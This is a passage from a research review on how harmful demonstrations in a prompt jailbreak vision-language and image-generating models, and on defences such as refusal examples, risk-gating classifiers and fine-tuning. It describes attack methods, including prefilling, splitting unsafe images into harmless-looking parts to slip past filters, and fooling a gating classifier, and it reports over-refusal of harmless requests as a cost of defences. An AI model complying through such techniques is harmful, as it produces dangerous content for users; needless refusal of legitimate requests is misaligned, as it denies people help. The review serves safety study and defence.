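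The rates are also averages over many requests. If some requests need a few examples and others need dozens, the average will rise quickly and then slowly, even if each example adds the same amount for a given request. Results for individual requests would show whether this is happening.

How much a few examples raise the rate of harmful answers depends on the rate without them. Eight examples multiplied Qwen3-VL-8B's odds of a harmful answer by about 3.8, which raised its rate from 26% to 58%. The same increase in odds would raise a rate of 0.1% only to about 0.4%. These figures suggest that eight examples don't outweigh strong safety training, but have a large effect on models that already answer a fair share of the requests. This fits the finding that eight examples usually did little to well-trained text-only models.

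### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence counts in full, no matter how many came before it. Bigelow and colleagues adopted the exponent q as an adjustment to match earlier measurements, so their success with it doesn't show that models follow the rule exactly.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the rule more directly. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian reasoner's predictions shouldn't depend on it. Its predictions also shouldn't drift, on average, when it generates further examples, because these contain no new information. Falck and colleagues ran Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. Predictions stayed stable over short runs of generated examples but drifted over longer ones, and the models' uncertainty didn't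 shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires. The paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The order of examples also matters for safety. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples usually had less effect when they were further from the final request. The simple version of the two-mode theory can't explain this because it considers only the number of examples. The full version lets each example's weight depend on what came before, so it can explain the finding, but that flexibility means it could fit almost any result.

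Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian formula and three others to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The four formulas' average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They describe the results as compatible with Bayesian learning but do not claim to have proved it.

Better evidence comes from changing a model's starting point and measuring how the curve changes. Bigelow and colleagues did this with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's hidden states to make a behaviour more or less likely. If steering changes the starting log-odds and examples add evidence, the total effect should be the sum of the two. Steering toward a behaviour should then reduce the number of examples needed to produce it, and steering away should increase that number.

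The study found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, using yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and up to 128 examples. The formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. It also predicted how many examples would make the unwanted answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. A theory based only on the shape of the curve would not have predicted the effect of steering. However, the study covers only one-word answers from text-only models, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini.

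### What the rival explanations predict

Three other explanations could account for some of the same results. Each makes a prediction that the others don't:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Examples are evidence about behaviour | Harmful examples raise the rate, refusals lower it, and a safer starting point doesn't change what each example adds |
| The model copies a format | Harmless answers in the same layout raise the rate as much as harmful ones |
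| The prompt is too long | Meaningless filler of the same length raises the rate just as much |
| Safety training on images is weak | A single picture raises the rate without any examples, and replacing it with a written description brings the rate back down |

Dai and Patel's mixed demonstrations are a good test of format copying. For one set of harmless examples, they had a model rewrite the harmful requests as safe ones while keeping the general sentence structure. They also shortened these examples to bring them closer in length to the harmful ones. Compliance still rose with the share of harmful examples in three of the four models, so the content mattered. Llama often copied the examples' opening words but still refused.

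Format can still affect how much an example counts. Ackerman and Panickssery found that harmful examples often stopped working on Llama when they used imitation turn markers. This is consistent with the evidence account, since text that doesn't look like a real conversation is weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves in one.

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the examples covered more kinds of harm, even though the number of examples and pictures stayed the same. This is evidence against both format and length as the main cause, because neither copying a format nor a long prompt would produce that difference. Length may still contribute, since dummy text made text-only models less safe when it followed a jailbreak instruction. Nobody has run the equivalent test with neutral pictures.

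Strong evidence supports weak safety training on images as an explanation for high zero-shot rates of unsafe output. Liu, Shang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful requests that it could answer without seeing a picture. It gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of them as text alone and 56.9% with a blank image added. The rate was 61.5% with the original pictures and 5.5% with written captions in their place. On a second set of requests, collected from known jailbreaks, adding a blank image raised the rate less, from 12.7% to 23.9%.

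Training a language model to accept images can itself weaken its refusals. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-Chat 7B this training in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, after filtering unsafe material out of the data. The model's attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on text-only requests and was 96.2% on requests with images. Adding safety examples with images to the training lowered the rate on requests with images to 3.1%. In a related model, safety training on text alone lowered the rate with images only from 95.4% to 90.8%.

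But this explanation doesn't predict that the rate will keep rising as examples are added, and text-only models show such a rise too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, eight examples multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 3.7 in the image attack and 3.5 in the text attack, averaged over the seven models. Altering the pictures instead of the wording therefore made little difference to what the examples added. (The text attack's prompts may have contained unaltered pictures, so this is not a clean comparison between prompts with and without images.)

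Weak training on images and evidence from examples are therefore compatible explanations. Weak training would raise the starting odds of a harmful answer, and examples would then multiply those odds. Liu, Shang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the effect of a picture on its own may be smaller in current systems.

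## Does the same happen when the output is an image?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a model produces unsafe images as the number of demonstrations in its prompt increases, the way Zhang and colleagues did for written answers. The evidence in this section is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from tests that gave image generators other kinds of context.

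### Which image generators can take examples?

Standard text-to-image models can't take demonstrations because they accept only a single description, not because they use diffusion. *Diffusion Transformers are Provably Optimal In-context Generators* (2026) gives a proof that a common type of diffusion network can, in principle, use demonstrations about as well as any method could.

Some working systems already use examples to generate or edit images. *Tree-of-Thoughts Reasoning for Text-to-Image In-Context Learning* (2026) names two, Prompt Diffusion and Analogist, and *VisualCloze* (2025) describes an image generator built around examples. In *CrossPair*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing image editor to copy a change from a single before-and-after pair. Such a pair is a demonstration because it shows an input and the response to it, and it would be a harmful demonstration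 if the "after" picture were unsafe. These systems are meant for tasks such as editing and restyling, and there seem to be no safety tests that give them harmful demonstrations.

Unified models can take full demonstrations, as in the pink car task, which ends with just the word "pink". Demonstrations could therefore lead to an unsafe image in two ways. They could make the model answer a prohibited request that it would otherwise refuse, as they do with text. Or the final request could be harmless, like "pink", and the pattern in the examples could supply the prohibited element. The experiments on vision-language models tested only the first way, because their final requests were prohibited.

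### The same unsafe picture, with more context

The best available comparison is *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests 15 models on seven tasks, three with text output and four with image output. In the simplest image task, the model draws a picture from a written request. In editing, it changes a given picture as instructed. In composition, it combines two pictures. In multi-turn editing, it draws a picture and then revises it three times.

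The researchers wrote 781 descriptions of unsafe pictures and adapted each one to all four image tasks, so the intended result stays the same while the input changes. In the tasks with more context, they tried to make every picture and instruction look harmless on its own. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) judged the outputs, and the attack success rate is the average of their verdicts. On a subset of the outputs, the judges' severity ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of three human raters.

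Ten of the models could do at least one of the image tasks with added context:

| Model | Written request only | Editing a picture | Combining two pictures | Multi-turn editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| UniPic 2.0 | 65.3% | 54.9% | – | 42.7% |
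| UniLiP | 60.5% | 36.2% | – | 46.7% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 44.4% | – | 23.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the danger of composition and multi-turn editing. GPT-5's results support this, with rates 8.4 points higher in composition and 4.9 points higher in multi-turn editing than for plain requests. Gemini's results support it only partly, since its rate rose by 9.9 points in multi-turn editing but hardly changed in composition, although the average severity in composition rose from 1.32 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 3.

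Each of the eight open models, by contrast, produced fewer unsafe images in every task with added context than it did from a written request alone. The models probably couldn't do the harder tasks. A model that fails to combine two pictures, or loses track of an edit by the fourth turn, will also fail when the requested picture is unsafe. Caution is an unlikely explanation, since Lee and colleagues note that open models generate an output whether or not the request is safe.

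A second benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, gives the opposite result for BAGEL. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, and it has 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. BAGEL's outputs were unsafe for about 36% of the written requests for images and 55% of the requests to edit a picture. In the UniSAFE results, the rates were 67% for written requests and 55% for editing.

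The choice of requests could explain the disagreement. Peng and colleagues used separate sets of requests for the two tasks, so the editing requests may have been easier to carry out or more clearly harmful. UniSAFE keeps the target the same, so it better shows the effect of adding a picture. Neither result supports a general rule that more context makes image generation less safe.

### Is there a refusal to weaken?

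Harmful demonstrations matter for text because they can overcome a refusal, but open unified models may not refuse unsafe image requests in the first place. Peng and colleagues counted explicit refusals separately, and the refusal rate for unsafe text-to-image requests was zero in every open unified model for which they report it. They attribute this to the models' design, which generates images in a separate stage that has no ready way to refuse.

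Peng and colleagues also found that refusals can nearly disappear from a unified model's text. BAGEL is built on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that replied safely to 98.1% of the benchmark's harmful requests for text. The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to refusal words at the start of its replies to 630 harmful written requests. The probability was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, about 0.002% for BAGEL, and 17% for Tar-7B, another unified model built on Qwen2.5-7B.

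When a model already complies with unsafe requests, demonstrations can't make it less safe by getting it to comply, but they could still make its unsafe pictures more accurate or detailed.

GPT-5 and Gemini turn down image requests differently from text requests. Lee and colleagues distinguished between the system blocking a request and the model declining it in words. On the image tasks, every refusal they saw from either product was a system block, and they suggest that additional safety filters may be responsible.

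This makes it risky to apply the previous section's evidence theory to image products. That theory is about the model, and a run of compliant answers won't necessarily change what a separate filter blocks. Harmful image demonstrations could even make an attack easier to catch, because they put prohibited pictures in the prompt, where an input filter can find them.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, eight examples multiplied the odds of a harmful written answer by 3.4 to 4.3. The same increase would raise GPT-5's rate of unsafe images from 26.4% to between 55% and 61%. These figures are not a forecast, because there is no evidence that examples affect a filter the way they affect a model's own tendency to refuse.

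### Why a reference picture is not a demonstration

A demonstration is a finished request and answer, separate from the current task. The model can follow its example without copying anything from it into the new picture. A reference picture, by contrast, supplies part of the new image, such as a face, an object or a style, and an earlier turn in an editing session supplies the draft that the model has to revise.

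Multi-turn editing comes closest to a series of demonstrations, because the history contains requests that the model carried out. But Lee and colleagues made each of those requests look harmless, so the earlier turns are at most benign demonstrations. The test also can't separate any effect of that history from the effect of having a draft to work on.

The increases for GPT-5 and Gemini also have a simpler explanation. A plain request describes the whole unsafe picture in one place. The other versions divide it among parts that look harmless, so a filter that checks the parts separately can miss it. Harmful demonstrations don't hide the unsafe content this way when the final request is itself prohibited, so the 8.4 points that composition added for GPT-5 can't be used to estimate what two image demonstrations would add. The results also don't show how the effect changes with the number of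 pictures or turns, because composition always used two pictures and multi-turn editing always had the same number of turns.

Some of the evidence carries over. A product that passes a safety test on single descriptions may do worse once users can add pictures or continue a conversation. The results are also relevant to prompts like the pink car one, in which the final request is harmless and the examples supply the rest. In both cases, the unsafe content is spread over several parts of the prompt, and the system has to consider them together to notice it. The comparison is loose, because the model would have to infer from the examples a pattern that an editing instruction normally states.

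*FLIRT* (2023), a method for finding prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures, gives its examples to the language model that writes the prompts, not to the image generator. It therefore doesn't supply the missing test of whether examples given to an image generator make its pictures unsafe.

### An attack that includes demonstrations

*UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. It put text demonstrations before a harmful request and asked for a reply with both text and an image. The demonstrations are benign examples of ordinary help, with invented questions and answers in a fixed structure. The attack also changes the surrounding instructions.

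The benchmark has 495 requests, 403 of them from MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4o-mini rated the severity of the text and image together from 0 to 10, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

| Model | Baseline | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.5% | 88.9% |
| BAGEL | 44.0% | 80.4% |

These increases are very large, but we can't tell what the demonstrations contributed, because Luo and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations or test them without the other changes. In text-only models, Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples could make a jailbreak instruction much more effective, and something similar may have happened here. It is just as possible that the instructions would have worked without any examples.

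The score also covers the text and image together, so a reply with dangerous text and a fairly innocent picture could reach a severity of 4. And part of the increase may come from more useful replies rather than fewer refusals, because the judge gives higher scores to content that someone could act on. This seems likely for BAGEL, whose success rate rose by 36 points even though it refused only 7.3% of the requests in Uni-SafeBench and so had little room to refuse less.

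For requests for sexual content, the rates fell under the attack, from 62.5% to 43.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 56.3% to 50.0% for BAGEL. There were only 32 such requests, so BAGEL's drop amounts to two of them.

Luo and colleagues describe systems in which a language model reads the prompt and writes a description, and a second component draws it. This suggests that demonstrations could affect the image by influencing only the language model. For a product with this design, the findings on written answers apply directly to the first step. An unsafe description then goes to an image generator that may not refuse unsafe requests, though filters on the description and the finished picture could still block the output.

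### Do image generators learn too little from examples to be at risk?

Several studies suggest that image generators make poor use of the examples in their prompts, which could, for now, limit the risk from harmful examples.

Xu and colleagues gave four existing unified models up to eight harmless demonstrations and averaged the change in score across all the demonstration counts. On tasks that end in an image, scores fell on average in all four models, by 0.3 points for BAGEL, 1.8 for Nexus-Gen-V2, 3.8 for UniWorld-V1 and 5.5 for Ovis-U1. Xu and colleagues state that image generation benefits less than understanding in every model. Their averages support this for BAGEL and UniWorld-V1, but Nexus-Gen-V2 and Ovis-U1 lost more on tasks that end in text.

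Examples had large effects on individual tasks, even though the average effect was near zero. Demonstrations raised BAGEL's score by an average of 26.1 points when it had to improve a degraded picture and by 10.8 when it had to draw a newly defined concept, but lowered it by 20.3 on detailed edits. When Xu and colleagues replaced well-chosen demonstrations with random ones, BAGEL's scores changed by 22.0% on image tasks, compared with 7.1% on understanding tasks. BAGEL is therefore sensitive to the choice of examples, but it often fails to use them well. Following a general pattern of compliance may take much less skill than copying a precise edit.

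*Show Me Examples* includes a harder test for commercial models. The prompt has a set of pictures with something in common, such as animals, and a final picture that shows two things, such as a dog and a vehicle. The model should draw a new picture that keeps only the thing that fits the set. Nano Banana got this right 46% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 40%. A model that always kept the more prominent of the two things could do about as well. Lee and colleagues treat the two names as the same model. If they are the same, the gap between the scores indicates how noisy this small test was. The example pictures have no requests attached, so they are not full demonstrations, but a model needs the same ability to find what they share.

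A model that the researchers trained for this task scored 93%, so the weakness is not inherent in image generation. On a larger, harder version of the task, the model's accuracy rose from 54.6% with two example pictures to 60.2% with four, but only to 60.9% with seven. When two of five examples were random pictures, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 39.8%. Even a generator that uses examples well may therefore gain little from more than four, and bad examples can make it less accurate.

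Training can also improve general-purpose models, though less easily. Xu and colleagues trained BAGEL on about 767,000 prompts with eight demonstrations each. Its best average score on image tasks rose from 60.5 to 68.6, but the average benefit from demonstrations rose only from −0.3 to 0.4 points. That benefit reached 4.9 points after they added a component that helps the model select relevant information from the demonstrations.

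The models in these tests are also no longer the strongest. *RS-Gen* (2026) includes scores on a test of temporal, causal, spatial and logical reasoning in images. BAGEL got 6.1%, Nano Banana 33.9%, Nano Banana Pro 48.3% and GPT-Image-2 49.4%. A model needs some of this reasoning to work out what several pictures have in common, although reasoning about pictures isn't the same as learning from examples.

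Lee and colleagues report that better image generators tend to be less safe, with a correlation of 0.53 between scores on a drawing benchmark and rates of unsafe images. That figure appears to rest on four models, too few to establish a trend. The results for composition and multi-turn editing are a better reason for concern. If the open models produced fewer unsafe images there only because they could not carry out the task, their rates should rise as they become more capable, unless developers also teach them to refuse.

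Weak in-context learning is therefore a poor long-term protection. Developers have ordinary reasons to strengthen it, since users want to give an image editor examples of what they want instead of describing it. Filters that check the finished image don't depend on this weakness, but they would also have to improve. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 already had safeguards when Lee and colleagues tested them, and still produced unsafe images for 26% and 44% of the plain written requests.

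## Can safe examples push a model the other way?

If examples of harmful answers make a model more likely to give one, examples of refusals should make it less likely to. Wei and colleagues proposed this approach, which they called in-context defence, in the same 2023 paper that reported the few-shot attack on text models. The developer adds to the prompt a few examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests.

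A defence has to lower the attack success rate while still letting the model answer harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Most of the disagreement about in-context defence is about the second requirement.

### Where the refusal goes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested where to put a single refusal in a prompt. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, which gave harmful answers to 63.5% of requests after a long run of harmful examples (given as 32 in one place in the paper and 64 in another). One refusal at the start of the prompt lowered the rate to 58.0%, and one in the middle lowered it to 42.5%. When the refusal came at the end, after the request, the rate fell to 4.2%.

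That layout is odd because it puts a finished exchange between the question and the model's answer. The model apparently still responded to the question, since its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. Over-refusal rose by less than half a point on each of two tests.

Chen and colleagues argue that the refusal reverses a drift that harmful examples cause in the model's internal representation of the request. This can't be quite right, because each token in such a model draws only on the tokens before it, so text after the request can't change how the model represents the request. A simpler explanation is that the refusal works because it is the last thing in the prompt before the answer begins. This explanation also fits Dai and Patel's finding that harmful examples usually had the most effect right next to the final request.

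The effect of safe examples also depends on the instructions around them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added safe examples to two kinds of system prompt in text-only models. One gives the model the role of a safe assistant, and the other gives it the task of generating safe responses. Adding examples raised the rate of safe replies by 2.0% on average with the role prompt, but lowered it by 6.6% on average, and by up to 21.2%, with the task prompt. They suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from an instruction, though it isn't obvious why the role prompt wouldn't lose attention as well. A developer who adds example refusals to a prompt that already contains a safety instruction should check that they don't make the model less safe.

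### Refusals in medical models

In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) varied the number of safe examples given to two versions of LLaVA-Med, an open model that answers questions about medical images. They used 660 images, including CT, MRI and X-ray scans, and asked both harmless questions and harmful ones, such as how to fake an illness to get a prescription.

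The examples were text-only questions and answers. GPT-4o wrote the examples of ordinary help but declined to write harmful questions, so the researchers got those from a model without safety training and paired them with refusals.

| Model, examples and measure | 0 shots | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, refusals: harmful requests answered | 72.6% | 17.9% | 13.4% | 21.3% | 32.6% |
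| v1, refusals: harmless requests refused | 2.1% | 30.6% | 22.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| v1, ordinary help: harmful requests answered | 72.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| v1.5, refusals: harmful requests answered | 61.5% | 44.8% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 47.3% |
| v1.5, refusals: harmless requests refused | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| v1.5, ordinary help: harmful requests answered | 61.5% | 56.8% | 57.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% |

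Two example refusals in the prompt cut v1's harmful answers by about three quarters, but the model then refused nearly a third of harmless requests, including one to explain how environmental factors contribute to symptoms.

Xue and colleagues describe over-refusal as a problem that occurs with small sets of examples and eases with larger ones. The table supports that, but v1 also starts answering more harmful requests again after four examples. Subtracting the share of harmless requests refused from the share of harmful ones refused helps separate the two effects. The difference is 25 percentage points with no examples, and 52, 64, 66 and 61 points with two, four, eight and sixteen. From four examples on, the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart hardly changes, but it becomes less likely to refuse either kind. This is hard to reconcile with the simple evidence theory, which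 predicts that each added refusal example should make harmful answers rarer.

Version 1.5 uses Mistral instead of Llama 2 as its language model, and the refusals affected it much less in both directions. Examples of ordinary help also slightly reduced harmful answers in most cases, whereas in some text models such examples had increased harmful answers when they came after a jailbreak instruction.

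These rates depend on a crude keyword check. It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained words such as "sorry" or "illegal", and as an answer otherwise. A useless reply to a harmful question could therefore count as a successful attack, and a good medical answer that contains the word "illegal" would count as a refusal.

As a compromise, Xue and colleagues mixed refusals with examples of ordinary help. They compared the mixtures with a filter that refuses requests at random, which any useful defence should beat. With four refusals in the prompt, v1's harmful answers fell to 13.4% and it refused 22.8% of harmless requests. The random filter would have to refuse about 82% of harmless requests to achieve the same reduction. A larger share of refusals in the mixture gave more protection but also more over-refusal, so a developer can choose a balance between the two.

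The order of the examples mattered here as well. The models gave the fewest harmful answers when the refusals came last, but they also refused the most harmless requests. When the refusals came first, the defence barely worked. The researchers recommend shuffling the two kinds of example, which gave results in between.

They also tested the mixtures against noise added to the medical image, a computed string of characters added to the question, and two known jailbreak texts. The attacks raised the rate of harmful answers and the mixtures lowered it, though the paper shows these results only as curves. Refusals in the prompt also made it harder for the attack program to find noise that worked. But the program stopped after 20 steps, and an attacker who ran it for longer might have succeeded more often.

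### One or two examples in VSCBench

*VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models with requests that look alike but differ in safety. For example, a question about extracting a plant's active ingredients is harmless with a picture of roses but harmful with a picture of poppies. The model should answer the first and either refuse the second or warn about the danger.

They then added one or two worked examples, with pictures, to prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table, over-refusal includes needless warnings.

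| Model and topic | Harmful requests refused or flagged: 0 / 1 / 2 shots | Over-refusal: 0 / 1 / 2 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, pornography | 6.3% / 71.2% / 65.3% | 1.3% / 4.0% / 8.7% |
| Gemini, discrimination | 72.0% / 85.2% / 82.7% | 3.3% / 8.1% / 7.5% |
| Claude, pornography | 92.7% / 93.7% / 92.3% | 8.9% / 20.0% / 9.3% |
| Claude, discrimination | 94.7% / 97.3% / 96.0% | 37.6% / 15.8% / 16.5% |

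After a single example, Gemini went from flagging almost none of the harmful requests about pornography to flagging most of them. A written instruction to first check the picture for unsafe content had raised the rate only to 10.0%. One example is very unlikely to have taught Gemini to recognise such pictures, so it probably changed how the model responded to pictures it could already recognise.

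Claude had the opposite problem with discrimination, refusing or adding warnings to more than a third of the harmless requests. One example more than halved that share without making the model less careful about harmful requests, so examples don't have to increase over-refusal. VSCBench's examples pair both safe and unsafe requests with suitable responses, which may be why they worked better than refusals alone did in the medical models. But Geng and colleagues don't say whether the one-shot prompt used a safe or an unsafe request, so the change from zero examples to one is hard to interpret. Adding a second example slightly lowered the rate for harmful requests in all four rows.

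The examples also reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks. With one example, Gemini lost 4.9 points on yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture and 4.3 on science questions, while Claude lost 1.9 and 3.0. The safety figures make the models look safer than an attack success rate would, because a reply that gives a warning and then the harmful content still counts as safe.

### Adding examples only when a request looks risky

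Zhang and colleagues found that eight benign examples lowered ordinary accuracy by two or three points, so they built a gate that adds examples only to some requests. A small classifier, separate from the main model, gives each input a risk score between 0 and 1. The system leaves the prompt unchanged if the score is below a lower threshold, refuses the request if it is above an upper threshold, and otherwise inserts five benign examples just before the final request.

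The researchers trained the classifier on 520 harmful inputs and 520 ordinary picture questions. They then chose the thresholds by minimising

L = L(utility) + μ · L(robustness),

where the first term measures errors on harmless questions and the second measures how far replies to harmful requests are from a safe response. A larger μ favours safety. They used 0.7. Raising it to 1.0 lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 25.6% to 23.8%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 71.5 to 70.1.

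The next table compares defences on Qwen3-VL-8B against eight harmful examples with altered images:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 72.1 |
| Refusal examples with harmless pictures | 43.0% | 71.6 |
| Benign examples with altered pictures, always added | 38.1% | 70.3 |
| AdaShield, which adds a written safety prompt suited to the input | 36.4% | 70.8 |
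| ECSO, which turns the picture into text when necessary | 31.3% | 69.7 |
| The gate | 25.6% | 71.5 |

The paper doesn't specify whether the benign examples in the third row show refusals or ordinary help. They may have worked better than the refusals in the second row because their altered pictures look more like the attack.

The gate gave the best result, 25.6%, but that is almost the same as the model's 26.3% rate with no examples. The other open models showed a similar pattern. In three of them, the rate with the defence was within two points of the rate with no examples, and in the smallest it was about four points lower. The defence roughly cancels the effect of the harmful examples, but leaves a model that still answers about a quarter of the altered requests.

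The gate preserves accuracy on harmless questions because it is selective, but giving examples to fewer requests can't by itself make the harmful ones safer. Much of the extra safety comes from outright refusal. In the image attack, the gate refused 25.1% of the harmful requests, added examples to 74.6% and let 0.3% through. The attack success rate was 34.9% without refusal and 46.8% without the examples. The examples therefore reduced successful attacks more than refusal did, but about a third of the requests that received them still got a harmful answer.

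The gate depends on a classifier, which an attacker can try to fool. When the attack also aimed to lower the classifier's risk score, its success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 25.6% to 46.8%, or to 40.8% with a classifier hardened against such attacks. Adding examples to every prompt requires no classifier, and the ordinary attack then succeeded between 38.1% and 43.0% of the time. This method might be safer than the gate against an attacker who knows about the gate, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two under that attack.

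The gate is also weak against varied harmful examples, since it inserts the same fixed set of safe examples whatever the harm. For one request about illegal tax avoidance, it worked when the harmful examples came from two categories but failed when they came from four. The gate did also help against FigStep, which writes the harmful instruction inside the picture, cutting the attack's success rate from 15.0% to 7.5%.

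The study does not measure over-refusal separately. At its default setting, the classifier wrongly flags 2.4% of harmless inputs, but its harmless training data were general questions about pictures. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are harder to classify, and a medical or legal assistant would receive many of them.

### What refusals can't stop

Refusal examples mainly show a model how to begin its answer, but in some attacks the attacker writes the beginning. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first few words of the reply, such as an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* that ordinary refusal examples often did nothing against this attack. On one set of harmful requests, the text model Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers 92.5% of the time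 without examples and 93.7% with them. Increasing the number of refusal examples from two to sixteen made little or no difference.

Examples in which the assistant starts to agree, then writes "however" and refuses, worked much better. They lowered Vicuna-7B's rate to 15.2%. Larger sets worked better still, and eight examples may be the best balance between protection and length. But with these examples, most of the models refused many harmless requests, and larger models did so as much as smaller ones. The protection also weakened when the attacker added a second jailbreak. On another set of requests, a varied version of these examples held Vicuna-7B's rate to 10%, but the rate rose to between 72% and 78% when the attacker combined prefilling with any of three known jailbreak texts.

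Training avoids the need to put a defence in every prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, some of them long runs of bad exchanges that ended in a proper reply and others normal conversations. With the longest prompts they tested, the original model gave inappropriate replies to 21% to 46% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset, and insulted the user in about 96% of the insult tests. After training, all these rates were 4% or lower.

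The researchers also tested input sanitisation, in which the service strips out the special markers for user and assistant turns. An attacker is then left with only the imitation markers, which mostly failed on Llama. Sanitisation alone left inappropriate replies in more than half of the insult tests. Combining it with training reduced that share to 1% or 2%. The researchers suspect that sanitisation worked partly because a small model can't interpret unfamiliar markers. If so, sanitisation may protect larger models less.

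Unlike refusal examples, this training reduced over-refusal, and the model could still learn a new task from harmless examples. The trained model's style was worse, though. In ordinary long conversations, two AI judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20%. The tests used at most 48 examples because the researchers kept prompts within 8,192 tokens, although Llama-3.1-8B can take about 128,000.

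### Defences not yet tested with pictures

None of these studies used prompts that contain pictures to test a refusal after the final request, examples that change course midway, or training against long runs of harmful examples. Chen and colleagues tested their refusal on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accept images, but their attacks were in text. Sanitisation would need some adaptation, because removing markers from the text leaves writing inside a picture unchanged.

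There is also little evidence on how the balance between safe and harmful examples affects a model. The medical study varied the number of refusals, but its examples had no pictures and it did not mix refusals with harmful examples in the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues included both pictures and harmful examples, but always used five safe examples when comparing defences. It is unclear how many refusals it takes to offset eight harmful demonstrations in a vision-language model, or whether extra refusals eventually stop helping, as they did in LLaVA-Med.

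None of the studies tested safe examples on models that generate images. To refuse, such a model would have to reply in text instead of producing an image. The open unified models that Peng and colleagues tested never did this, so examples of refusals may have little effect on them.

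## How should this risk be measured?

A curve of attack success against shot count compares success rates at different numbers of examples, such as eight against four, or four against none. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity accurately. A shot-count curve can fail the first condition if the prompts differ in more than their number of harmful examples, and the second if the judge makes more mistakes at one shot count than at another.

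### What else does an example add?

Each added example brings a harmful answer, but it also lengthens the prompt, adds a picture, repeats a layout and introduces a topic. Comparing eight harmful examples with none measures all of these together. To separate them, researchers can put eight items before every request and change only what the items contain:

| Eight items before the request | What they share with the harmful examples |
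|---|---|
| Harmful requests, answered | – |
| The same harmful requests, refused | Topic, pictures and layout |
| Harmless requests, answered | Layout and willingness to help |
| Neutral text and pictures | Length and number of pictures |

The difference between neutral filler and an empty context measures the effect of length and extra images. The difference between harmful examples and filler measures what the examples add beyond that. Examples of ordinary help test whether the examples have to be harmful, or whether any series of helpful answers would have the same effect. Examples of refusals keep the topic fixed but may themselves lower the rate of unsafe outputs, so both they and the harmful examples need to be compared with the filler. The final request and the system instruction must stay the same throughout, because dummy text placed after a jailbreak instruction weakened the safeguards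 of some text-only models.

No published multimodal study appears to have run all four. Two studies from 2026 separated other causes of unsafe answers, and their methods would also work for demonstrations.

### Combining every factor with every other

In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a factorised design, which tests every combination of factors. They worded each of 272 harmful aims in six ways, such as a fictional story or an academic analysis. They paired each wording with five kinds of picture, and gave the instruction either as text or as writing inside the picture. They sent the resulting 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 prompts to 16 models. Any two wordings can therefore be compared on the same aims, pictures and models.

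Wording mattered more than pictures or the form of the instruction. The average attack success rate across the 16 models was 23% when the prompt gave the model a system role and 64% when it asked for a story. Demonstrations that also introduce a new format could have a large effect because of the format alone.

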